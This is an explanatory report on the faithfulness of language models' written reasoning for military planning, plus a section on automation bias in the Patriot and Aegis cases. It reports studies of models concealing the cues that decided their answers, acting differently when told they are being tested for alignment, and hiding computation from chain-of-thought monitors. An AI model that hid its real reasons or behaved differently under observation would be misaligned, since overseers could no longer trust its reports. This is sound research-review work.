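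The larger problem is that exam questions are unlike staff work. They are short, with four options, one correct answer and a single planted cue, while a staff prompt has many pages and many partial influences. A staff prompt also includes plenty of facts that favour either course of action, which probably makes it easier to write a good rationale without mentioning the cue that mattered.

### Preferences buried in files

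Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested a setting closer to office work. They asked 15 open-weight models for positions on contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompts contained evidence of the user's leanings in a profile, emails, Slack messages, personal notes or browsing history.

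The researchers presented the evidence either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, which is how an AI agent receives a document it has looked up. They also presented it either as a plain summary of the user's preference or as raw material from which the model had to infer that preference.

They then applied a stricter measure than a mention, counting an explanation only if the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. On all 15 models, such records were rarer when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and rarer for raw material than for a summary. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for the Chinese model GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B, from the American research institute Ai2.

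Gema and colleagues also combined the rate of following a preference with the rate of recording it, which avoids the problem with the Qwen and Seed comparison:

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half of all answers follow the user's preference and 40% of those record the decision to do so, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the preference without recording that decision. The measure is imperfect because an answer can agree with a user's preference without being influenced by it. The researchers reduced this problem by dropping cases where the model took a firm position when given no cue.

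Instructing models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between how often they disclosed cues in the user's message and cues from a tool, but only for seven models. For Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mostly because the model disclosed cues in the user's message less often. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning had little consistent effect.

The commander's note in the example was in the pasted prompt, and these results suggest a model is more likely to acknowledge an influence there. An agent that found the same preference in a long email thread would probably be less open about it. The experiment used opinions rather than plans, and the researchers wrote the tool call instead of letting the model choose it. But the difference was in the same direction for every model, and military systems that collect their own documents are moving toward the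 condition in which models disclosed less.

### Is an omission a false account?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test is too harsh because it confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation runs in parallel across a large network, so any short prose account of it has to leave things out. An explanation can omit the hint and still report other steps that contributed to the answer.

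Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the bad results on three small models, where at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful by the usual hint test. They then tried other tests, such as replacing the chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had mattered. Some of the supposedly unfaithful chains passed such tests, including more than half of them in some models. A cue could also affect the answer partly by changing what the model wrote in the chain, even when the chain never mentioned the cue. They later extended the work to reasoning models.

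Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models mention a cue more often when given several attempts. For the professor cue, Google's Gemma 3 had a close to 90% chance of mentioning the professor in at least one of 16 explanations, while the other two models stayed below 50%. For cues in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts hardly raised the chance. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that many single explanations were merely incomplete, but repetition alone would produce some rise. A model that mentions the cue in one explanation out of ten has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, of mentioning it at least once in 16.

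The distinction between incomplete and false is sound, and it matters to engineers who want to learn from the chain of thought. It helps a commander less, since an incomplete rationale can omit the deciding factor. A commander who reads one rationale also does not benefit from the other 15 that might have mentioned it.

Researchers commonly make the mistake of treating any chain of thought as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that nearly a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also regarded them as a way to interpret the model, and 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems did.

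### When a model needs its written reasoning

The best case for reading chains of thought comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) points out that the usual cues are very easy to use. A model can use "the professor thinks it is C" without writing anything down, so there is little reason for the cue to appear in the chain. If the cue is complicated, though, the model has to work it out in the chain.

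METR tested this with mathematics problems that the models could not solve unaided. Each problem needed a number as the answer, which ruled out lucky guesses among four options. METR gave the models 131 kinds of clue, some trivial and some requiring several steps, such as a brainteaser in an email exchange, and measured how confidently the model could decode each clue without a chain of thought. In 21,272 runs where the clue was too complex to use without a chain of thought, METR found only three in which the chain plausibly showed neither the decoding steps nor an admission that the model was using a clue.

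That is a much better result than Young's, partly because METR used a looser standard, which it calls relaxed faithfulness. A chain passed if it showed the main steps of working out the clue, even if it never mentioned that a clue existed. When METR's judge required an explicit mention, the models were unreliable even on complex clues.

METR also built a detector, a language model that read the problem, the chain and the answer without seeing the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on trivial clues. This is perhaps less surprising in mathematics, where a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious if there is no real derivation behind it. A recommendation of B over A gives no such sign, because there are always real arguments for B, and a chain that lists them looks much like ordinary staff analysis.

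Two papers from September 2026 help explain why difficulty matters. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) planted a mistake in one step of a model's chain of thought, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the final answer was still right, the planted step had not controlled it. If the answer was wrong, the model had probably been relying on the written reasoning.

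On school arithmetic problems, which Google's Gemma 2 model answered correctly 86.5% of the time, the mistake planted in the written reasoning led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases. On a collection of hard reasoning tasks, where the model's accuracy was 57.9%, it did so in 40.9% of cases. The kind of mistake mattered much less than the task. The written reasoning therefore had little effect on answers to the easy tasks but a substantial effect on answers to the hard ones. The models tested were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the test measures only whether the text affects the answer, not whether it reports everything else that did.

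Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the weight of each step directly. They stopped a chain at a given step, let the model finish it 50 times, and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. The importance of a step is then

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

where V(*s*) is the chance of reaching that answer from the text so far, *s*, and Q(*s*, *a*) is the chance once the model has added step *a*. In one geometry problem, a step that found a sign error raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. A similar-sounding step, in which the model also announced that it would check its work, changed nothing.

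Harder problems again had more steps that mattered. Other language models were poor at identifying those steps by reading. The best general-purpose judge reached about a ninth of the highest score that noise in the data allowed. Judges trained for the task did much better on chains that ended in a wrong answer, but still did poorly on chains that ended in a right one. If specialised software can't reliably tell which sentences mattered in a correct argument, a staff officer reading quickly probably can't either.

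Du and colleagues then gave a small Qwen model 100 accounts of everyday conflicts in which readers had strongly agreed that the author was in the wrong, and added a cue saying that the author was not. The model's agreement with the cue rose from 37% to 95%. The share of responses with at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer fell from 58% to 15%. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but in most cases the answer was practically settled before the reasoning began.

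This is the main difficulty in applying METR's reassurance to planning. Comparing two courses of action is hard enough that a model may well need to write out its fuel and timing calculations, which staff can then check. The note that the commander favours B takes one line to state and no working to apply, so it can settle the recommendation without leaving much in the chain of thought. A complex hidden motive, such as a plan to sabotage an operation over several steps, would be more likely to show. Reading the chain of thought is therefore a better safeguard against elaborate misconduct than against simple deference, which is the more common problem in a headquarters.

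The protection may also shrink as models improve, because it depends on how difficult the task is for the particular model. Among the Qwen models that Du and colleagues tested without a thinking mode, the share of responses likely to be correct from the first step rose from 25% for the smallest to 39% for the largest. If this year's model has to work through a comparison in writing, its successor may need to write much less.

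### Evidence on frontier models

Most published hint tests use open-weight models, whose chains of thought researchers can read in full. Gema and colleagues tested models as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and found the same weakness. There is less evidence on the leading commercial models, and it is older. Chen and colleagues' 25% figure is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. There seems to be no published rate for the versions of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT that officers use on GenAI.mil.

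*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested more recent commercial models in a different kind of experiment. It measured whether models get better at arithmetic when the text before the answer contains filler tokens, which carry no reasoning but give the model more rounds of computation. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 51.0% to 61.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points, but that figure is less certain because the researchers had to test that model differently. GPT-5.2 gained only 3 points and did slightly worse on multiplication.

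The filler contained no working, so readers of the text could not see the extra computation behind those gains. This shows that some strong models can do useful work that they never write down, and that even a full transcript of the chain of thought may not record all of the computation. It doesn't show that these models omit their reasons when they compare plans.

### Judging an explanation by its predictions

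Looking for a planted cue works only when the tester knows what to plant. A more general test is how well a reader can use the explanation to predict what the model will do when the input changes, which researchers call counterfactual simulatability. If the model's stated reason for choosing B is supply, then changing the supply figures should be able to change its answer, and deleting the commander's note should not.

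*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) scores how faithful a model's stated reasoning is. A second language model, the simulator, receives the original question, the first model's reasoning and answer, and a changed version of the question. It then predicts the first model's answer to the changed version. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. The simulator also makes a prediction without seeing the reasoning, which shows whether the reasoning helped. Sometimes a convincing but unfaithful explanation leads the simulator to the wrong prediction.

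In the staff's case, a simulator that read the paragraph on supply and civilian risk would predict that the model still recommends B without the note. The model in fact recommends A, so the paragraph fails. This test also penalises the opposite fault, a model that blames a cue which had no effect. Hase and Potts therefore combined the share of real influences caught with the share of false alarms:

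score = √(share of real influences caught × (1 − false-alarm rate))

A monitor that catches 90% of the influences and raises false alarms in 20% of the other cases scores √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 85%. One that always reports an influence catches them all but scores zero, because it raises a false alarm in every other case.

The score can also serve as a training target. Hase and Potts ran models with and without a cue, found the explanations that misled the simulator, and had the model rewrite them to state the influence. They then trained the model toward the rewritten explanations and away from the originals. Monitoring accuracy for cues rose by 35 points, more than when they described the test in the prompt or let the model reason for longer. Larger models were no more faithful before the training, but they gained more from it.

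The improvement was much smaller, at 2 points, when the question was varied in a general way rather than by removing a cue. The training also did not carry over from cues that recommend an answer to cues that argue against one. A model trained this way might report a note saying that the commander favours B but omit one saying that the commander dislikes A, although both would push it in the same direction. This suggests that the model had learned to report certain kinds of cue more than it had gained a general ability to describe its own behaviour. Zaman and Srivastava had warned that developers might train models to name hints without making their explanations reflect the factors that actually influenced their answers.

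Training for honest reporting also leaves the deference in place. Hase and Potts say plainly that their model may still defer to the supposed professor, provided that its reasoning admits it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that developers should train models for self-consistency, describe both options in one framework. They score a model on pairs of related inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and its outputs, *y*₁ and *y*₂:

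φ = 0 if the outputs are related as they should be, and −1 if they are not

For deference, the two inputs differ only in the user's stated preference, and the outputs should match. A model that recommends B with the note and A without it therefore scores −1. For explanations, the stated reasons should account for any difference between the outputs. A developer can multiply the average score by a weight that sets how much consistency counts, then add the result to the ordinary training objective.

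Someone still has to decide which inputs should not affect a model's recommendation. A commander's intent is a legitimate part of planning, and a model that ignored it would plan badly. The staff needs a model that follows the commander's stated objectives, resists hints about which answer would please, and reports when either has changed its recommendation. Pres and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could score well on consistency by becoming vague or overcautious, and they cite an experiment in which consistency training increased deference to users. Their position paper offers a way to specify the goal, but little evidence yet that developers can reach it for open-ended work such as planning.

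## What is known about models' reasons in military and crisis tasks?

No published study seems to have tested whether the reasons a language model gives for a military recommendation are the ones that led to it. Researchers have measured how models decide in simulated wars and collected hundreds of thousands of words that models wrote about those decisions, but they have not systematically compared the two. An experiment from September 2026 measured the decisions carefully enough that adding a question about reasons would make it a test of faithfulness.

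### Twenty models and a decision to start a war

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) gave 20 language models the role of a national leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to change another government's policy. The prompt gave forecasts for five factors: probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each forecast was either "low" or "high", giving 32 possible scenarios. The models replied with a number from 0 (definitely do not start the war) to 100 (definitely start it). They included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, so the study is more recent than most of the evidence on faithfulness.

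Every model judged every scenario ten times, then ten more times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start of the prompt. This made 12,800 judgments (20 × 32 × 10 × 2).

The added sentence contained no information about the war, but it lowered average willingness to start one by 13.43 points, from 20.72 to 7.29. All 20 models gave lower scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash's average fell least, by 5.41 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell most, by 26.77 points to 0.06.

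The sentence also changed how much each factor mattered. Scores clustered near zero when it was present, so Chupilkin expressed changes in standard deviations to make the two conditions comparable. The table shows how far the average score moved when a factor went from low to high. Success and domestic support raised scores, and the other three factors lowered them.

| Factor | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
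|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Without the sentence, probability of success was the largest factor for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims was the largest factor for 12. Nine models switched from success to civilian victims, and none switched the other way.

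When models knew someone was testing them, the weights they gave to success and domestic support clearly fell, while the rise in the weight of civilian victims was small enough to be chance. Civilian victims ranked first mainly because the arguments for war counted for less, so the ranking doesn't show that models care more about civilians when they know they are being tested.

### How the scores reveal the weights

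Researchers call this design a conjoint experiment, and it works because the scenarios are balanced. Half of the 32 have a high probability of success and half a low one, and both halves contain exactly the same combinations of the other four factors. Apart from random variation, any difference between their average scores must therefore come from the probability of success:

weight of a factor = average score when it is high − average score when it is low

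For one model in one condition, each average covers 160 judgments (16 scenarios × 10 repetitions). Chupilkin calculated the weights with a regression, which gives the same answer as this subtraction when the design is balanced.

The officer who deleted the commander's note did the same thing with a single factor. Varying five factors at once also shows how much each matters relative to the others. But the weights are averages, so they can hide cases where the effect of one factor depends on another. Economic cost, for example, might matter a great deal when success is likely and hardly at all when it isn't. As Chupilkin points out, the weights also describe only how outputs change with inputs, not what happens inside the model.

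Following the prompt, the models returned only scores, without rationales, so the study does not measure faithfulness. Two models that put success first could produce identical data even if one would state this in a rationale and the other would write that it put civilians first.

### Adding a question about reasons

A researcher could rerun the experiment and ask each model to rank the five factors by how much they affected its score. The numbers below are invented and are for one imaginary model run without the alignment sentence.

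| Factor | Average when high | Average when low | Recovered weight | Recovered rank | Stated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 34 | 10 | +24 | 1 | 2 |
| Civilian victims | 15 | 29 | −14 | 2 | 1 |
| Domestic support | 27 | 17 | +10 | 3 | 5 |
| Military victims | 19 | 25 | −6 | 4 | 3 |
| Economic cost | 20 | 24 | −4 | 5 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation is a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones:

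ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of factors and *d* is the difference between a factor's two ranks. The differences are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, so their squares add up to 8, and ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

The imaginary model's account is misleading where it matters most, even though the correlation looks respectable. The account ranks civilian victims first, although success changed the model's score much more, and it ranks domestic support last, although that changed the score by ten points. A reader would imagine a leader who puts civilian lives first and ignores popularity. Anyone reporting such a test should therefore publish both rankings as well as the correlation.

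Adding the alignment sentence would make the test more informative. Suppose one of the nine models that switched gave civilian victims as its main reason both with and without the sentence. That explanation would be accurate with the sentence and false without it. An evaluator who told the model it was being tested would then find its rationales faithful, while staff using the same model for ordinary work would get unfaithful ones.

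*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, warns that asking a model for an explanation may change its decision. A researcher therefore could not reuse Chupilkin's scores and would have to recover the weights from runs in which the models also gave reasons.

The other complication is that a rationale explains one decision, while the weights average over 32 scenarios. A rationale could correctly name civilian victims as the deciding factor in a particular case even if success usually matters more. Each scenario has five neighbours, each differing from it in exactly one factor, so comparing its scores with theirs can show which factor mattered most in that scenario, although ten repetitions would probably be too few for a clear answer.

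### The same comparison on civilian choices

Researchers have already compared the weights models state with the weights recovered from their choices on everyday decisions. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each facing a different kind of decision, such as which condo to buy. Each person had random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights.

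The researchers recovered the weights from the models' new choices, then asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between reported and recovered weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. It was close to zero for versions that had not been trained on the choices, so the trained models were not just guessing what most people want. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised both correlations to about 0.75.

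A model's account of its priorities can therefore be informative. But with a correlation of 0.54, the accounts explain only about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54²), and they described preferences that the researchers had just trained into the models.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) examines 314 decisions in which the factor a model named as its main reason differed from the one inferred from its pattern of choices. Removing the evidence about the inferred factor changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, and removing the evidence about the stated factor changed it in 36.0%. The stated reason often had some influence, but the pattern of choices was a better guide to what affected the decision. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a similar comparison to identify the kinds of influence that explanations leave out.

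*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers more favourable evidence. It tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and found that their explanations helped an observer predict their answers to related questions. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that explanations contain information specific to the model that wrote them, beyond a sensible argument for the answer. A commander therefore has reason not to dismiss rationales as pure invention, but rationales can improve predictions on average and still omit the factor that decided a particular case.

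Moral choices are perhaps closer to war. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) added influences, such as a user's stated preference, to questions about whom to save. When a model's reasoning rejected the influence, the median effect on its choices was zero. When the reasoning never mentioned the influence, the effect was very strong in some cases. Each comparison used only about eight responses per condition, so some of those effects may be due to chance.

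### Reasons for escalation

When military studies collect models' reasons, researchers mostly just read them. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in which eight copies of a model each governed a fictional country for 14 turns. On each turn, every copy wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning, then chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models tested escalated in some form, often in sudden, hard-to-predict jumps.

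The written reasons often cited deterrence or the advantage of striking first. For example, GPT-3.5 justified a full nuclear attack on a rival that had acquired nuclear weapons as a way to "neutralize their nuclear threat". GPT-4-Base once wrote, "We have it! Let's use it." This version of GPT-4 lacked the usual training to follow instructions and behave safely.

The first explanation is clearly more plausible because it resembles something a strategist might write, but that does not make it more faithful. Training teaches a model to write acceptable prose, and GPT-3.5 may have been no better than the base model at reporting what caused its choices.

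Rivera and colleagues suggested that models may escalate because scholars of international relations have written more about escalation than about de-escalation. They did not test this. If they are right, a rationale about Purple's missiles would leave out part of the cause, which lies in the training data. They also proposed pausing a simulation just before an escalation and rerunning it many times to see how consistently the model escalates. Changing one fact in each rerun would also test the model's stated reasons.

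Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, collected about 780,000 words of reasoning from 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. It also had to write a private rationale and explain how its action fitted its forecast.

At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but at middle levels it went further than it had signalled in 70% of cases. This mismatch doesn't show that its rationales were unfaithful, because the signals were messages to an opponent and the game allowed bluffing. According to Payne, Claude acknowledged the strategy in its private reasoning.

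Payne considers whether the models' private reasoning informed their decisions or merely accompanied them, and finds evidence both ways. The models wrote their assessments before choosing, so the assessments could not be excuses for choices already made. Claude also described a limit short of all-out nuclear war and never deliberately crossed it. But in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 kept writing that its position was getting worse but still chose restraint, and it lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won 75% of them.

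Payne thinks GPT-5.2's restraint suggests that habits from training can override a model's written strategic reasoning. A simpler reading, at least for some turns, is that the model was cautious for a reason it gave, even if the caution lost the game. GPT-5.2 also wrote that it aimed to avoid "a spiral into actual nuclear employment". The transcripts alone aren't enough to determine which reading is right.

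Having a model write its assessment before it chooses an action does not show that the assessment led to the choice, because a hidden influence can shape both, as the commander's note could in the staff's prompt. Payne's design would allow a better test because the software passes the text of each phase to the next. An experimenter could replace a gloomy assessment with a confident one and see whether the action changed.

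In 21 games, the models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. At most, they returned to the starting position. A commander who read the rationale for a single turn would see a reasonable argument for standing firm in that situation, but could hardly tell from it that the models never made concessions.

### Advice that changes between runs

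Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, studied a task closer to staff work. They asked five models to recommend a course of action, in their own words, to a president facing a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. They gave each model the same prompt 20 times and compared every pair of answers, 190 pairs in all, with BERTScore (*B*), which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning:

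inconsistency = average of 1 − *B*(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) over all pairs of answers

Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. In a separate check on general questions, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. Scores of 0.25 or more counted as a real difference in meaning. All five models' recommendations varied far more than rewording alone would explain, and some pairs had almost nothing in common.

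They then switched off random sampling and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most of the models, this could produce even more inconsistency than sampling had. A prompt's wording can therefore influence the recommendation, and a model's rationale seems unlikely to mention this. If the staff wrote "the enemy holds the bridge" and got plan A, then wrote "the bridge is in enemy hands" and got plan B, the model would probably give each plan its own military justification.

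A model can give inconsistent advice and still explain it faithfully. If it rates two plans almost equally, it will often switch between them, and its rationale could accurately describe the choice as close. These models also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. But a staff that runs a prompt once can't tell whether a second run would produce the same advice, even if the explanation sounds confident.

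### Rules cited and rules followed

A rationale can also be wrong about the rules it cites. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented in May, has 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation. The best of the 21 models averaged 95.4% across categories and the weakest 81.1%. In their discussion, the researchers add that some models "hallucinate rules or invent constraints when asked to justify actions".

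This is worrying, but the paper gives no rate or examples, and the benchmark scored only the chosen answers and refusals, so it is better treated as an observation than as a measured result. An invented rule is easier to catch than an omitted influence because a legal adviser can check whether the rule exists. A rationale that cites a real rule would pass that check even if the rule played no part in the decision.

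*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. It scored how often each model named the legal constraints that applied and how often its recommendation obeyed them. Claude Opus 4.6 named 90.4% of the constraints and complied in 92.0% of cases. Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, named 25.4% and complied in 31.0%.

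Models that named more constraints also complied more often, and Li and colleagues infer that most violations come from failing to recognise a constraint. That is plausible, but stronger models may just be better at both naming constraints and complying with them. All nine models also complied slightly more often than they named the constraint. If the two rates count the same constraints, models sometimes made lawful recommendations without stating the relevant law, so something other than stating it must have led to those recommendations, perhaps only luck. To find out whether a named constraint affected a recommendation, a researcher would have to remove the constraint, for example by replacing the hospital in a scenario with an empty warehouse, and see whether the recommendation changed.

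Other military benchmarks exclude models' reasons by design. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) measured how often models chose civilian targets in 90 simulated conflicts, and stated that the study evaluates decisions "rather than probing internal reasoning".

### What the general tests allow one to infer

The Defense Department or its vendors may have tested the faithfulness of military rationales but not published the results. Without published results, the best evidence is the general research, including the hint tests on exam questions. It gives fairly firm support to the conclusion that some military rationales will omit what decided the recommendation. Military staffs use the same kinds of models, which produce explanations in the same way, and nothing about a military subject would obviously make those explanations more faithful.

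How often this happens in a planning cell is unknown, because rates in the hint tests varied too much between models and cues for any one figure to apply there.

Models' rationales for military recommendations would probably also overstate the respectable factors, though nobody has shown this. Domestic support clearly affected the models' choices in Chupilkin's experiment, but a model might leave it out of a rationale, because models learn from people's judgments of what looks good and a leader who cited popularity as a reason for starting a war would look bad. A model might also cite civilian harm when it had little effect on the recommendation, because almost any military recommendation reads better for mentioning it. If this guess is right, commanders should be most careful with rationales that give exactly the reasons a conscientious officer would want to hear.

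A researcher could test the guess on the staff's choice between A and B by varying the supply estimate, the civilian estimate, the road survey and the note about the commander's preference. Two versions of each would make 16 prompts. Running each prompt ten times would take 160 runs, only half the number Chupilkin collected for each model in each condition.

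## What is automation bias, and what has it done in military settings?

Automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice from software and to overlook problems the software did not report. It probably contributed to the deaths of three airmen in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. US officials have told reporters that over-reliance on AI helped cause the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, although the Defense Department has not published its findings. In both cases, people also lacked information that might have exposed the error, so it is hard to say how much excessive trust contributed.

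### Errors of commission and omission

A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system raised no alarm. If the staff's model recommends B because of an outdated road survey and the commander approves it, the commander has made an error of commission. If a bridge on the route has collapsed and nobody checks the latest imagery because the model didn't mention it, the staff has made an error of omission. Omissions are probably harder to catch in a meeting, because there is no statement on the screen for anyone to dispute.

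*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports the classic laboratory result. The researchers had students monitor gauges during simulated flights and gave half of them an automated aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. They told the students that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

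The students had the correct information in front of them, so their mistakes are clear examples of automation bias. Following wrong advice when all the available evidence agrees with it is a different kind of mistake, and telling a person who makes it to trust the machine less would not help much. Real accidents often involve both kinds of mistake.

### Why people stop checking

The simplest cause of automation bias is that relying on the software saves effort. Checking a recommendation properly can take as long as doing the work without the software. Attention is also limited, so a staff officer who is answering radios and updating a map tends to neglect whatever the software seems to be handling. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when their mental workload is high.

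People trust a system more after it has been right. If a model's first 20 recommendations hold up, the staff has gained little from checking them and may not check the 21st. A more accurate system can therefore produce more automation bias. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A good system makes fewer wrong recommendations, so total errors may still fall, but people are less likely to catch the errors that remain.

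People may also take less responsibility when they share a task with a machine, much as they do in a group. In a headquarters, the analyst may expect the commander to check the recommendation, the commander may assume the analyst already has, and both may assume the software would have flagged any serious problem.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and explained much of it by how people divide their attention. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Their conclusion does not rule out that training could make errors less frequent. Having an experienced commander and a second reviewer therefore does not guarantee that someone will notice a bad recommendation.

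Language models may add to the risk of omission because they often leave out warnings about weak evidence when someone asks for practical advice. Okumura gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, statistics that were too weak to show cause and effect. When asked for academic scrutiny, the models warned of this weakness in 91.7% to 100% of responses, depending on the model. When asked for practical recommendations based on the same statistics, they did so in only 6.7% to 18.3%. The scenarios concerned companies adopting AI rather than military plans, but a military staff that relies on a model to point out weak evidence may also not be warned.

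### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at those it classifies as threats. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot crew's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew checked it with Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and a limited view of the surrounding airspace because the battery's own communications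 equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The crew looked for other evidence, and the one check they could make quickly seemed to confirm the mistake. The strongest sign of automation bias is that they fired without waiting. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the crew had learned to fire early and trust the system. It also blamed the software's classification criteria, which were broad enough to cover a friendly jet, and training that had not prepared the crew to recognise false alarms.

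*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a 2005 review of Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department. The board traced the shootdowns to a series of human and machine failures, and criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software as poorly suited to the mission. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default, so Patriot could fire unless a person stopped it. In some of the 2003 incidents, however, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong target.

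That confirmation met the formal requirement for a human decision. But Hawley (2017), drawing on more than 35 years of work on Army air defence as an engineering psychologist, concluded in *Patriot Wars* that a semi-automatic system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

Blaming only the crews also overlooks decisions engineers made years earlier. Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that Patriot's accidents came largely from a gap between the Army's users and its software contractors. In an earlier failure, during the 1991 Gulf War, the system tracked missiles less precisely the longer its computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for that long.

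### Aegis and the opposite mistake

The Navy's Aegis system does much the same job from ships and can also fire without human input. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the two systems to show that an organisation can make automation bias more or less likely even when the technology is similar.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual practice** | Automatic engagement was the default | Several qualified sailors help to identify each contact, and can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode |
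| **Training** | Critics said that it stressed rote drills over judgement | A manual warned that identification equipment might be faulty |
| **Best-known error** | In 2003 the software misclassified friendly aircraft and crews did not stop the engagement | In 1988 the software correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft and the crew reported a descending military one |

In 1988, the USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and its crew had received warnings of an attack that weekend. Favouring human judgement can therefore fail badly too, and a commander who ignored software because of the Patriot cases would take on a different risk.

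It is less certain that the Vincennes crew distrusted Aegis. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that the crew rejected it, and cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to dismiss good advice because it comes from software. The crew was under extreme stress and might instead have misread the screen.

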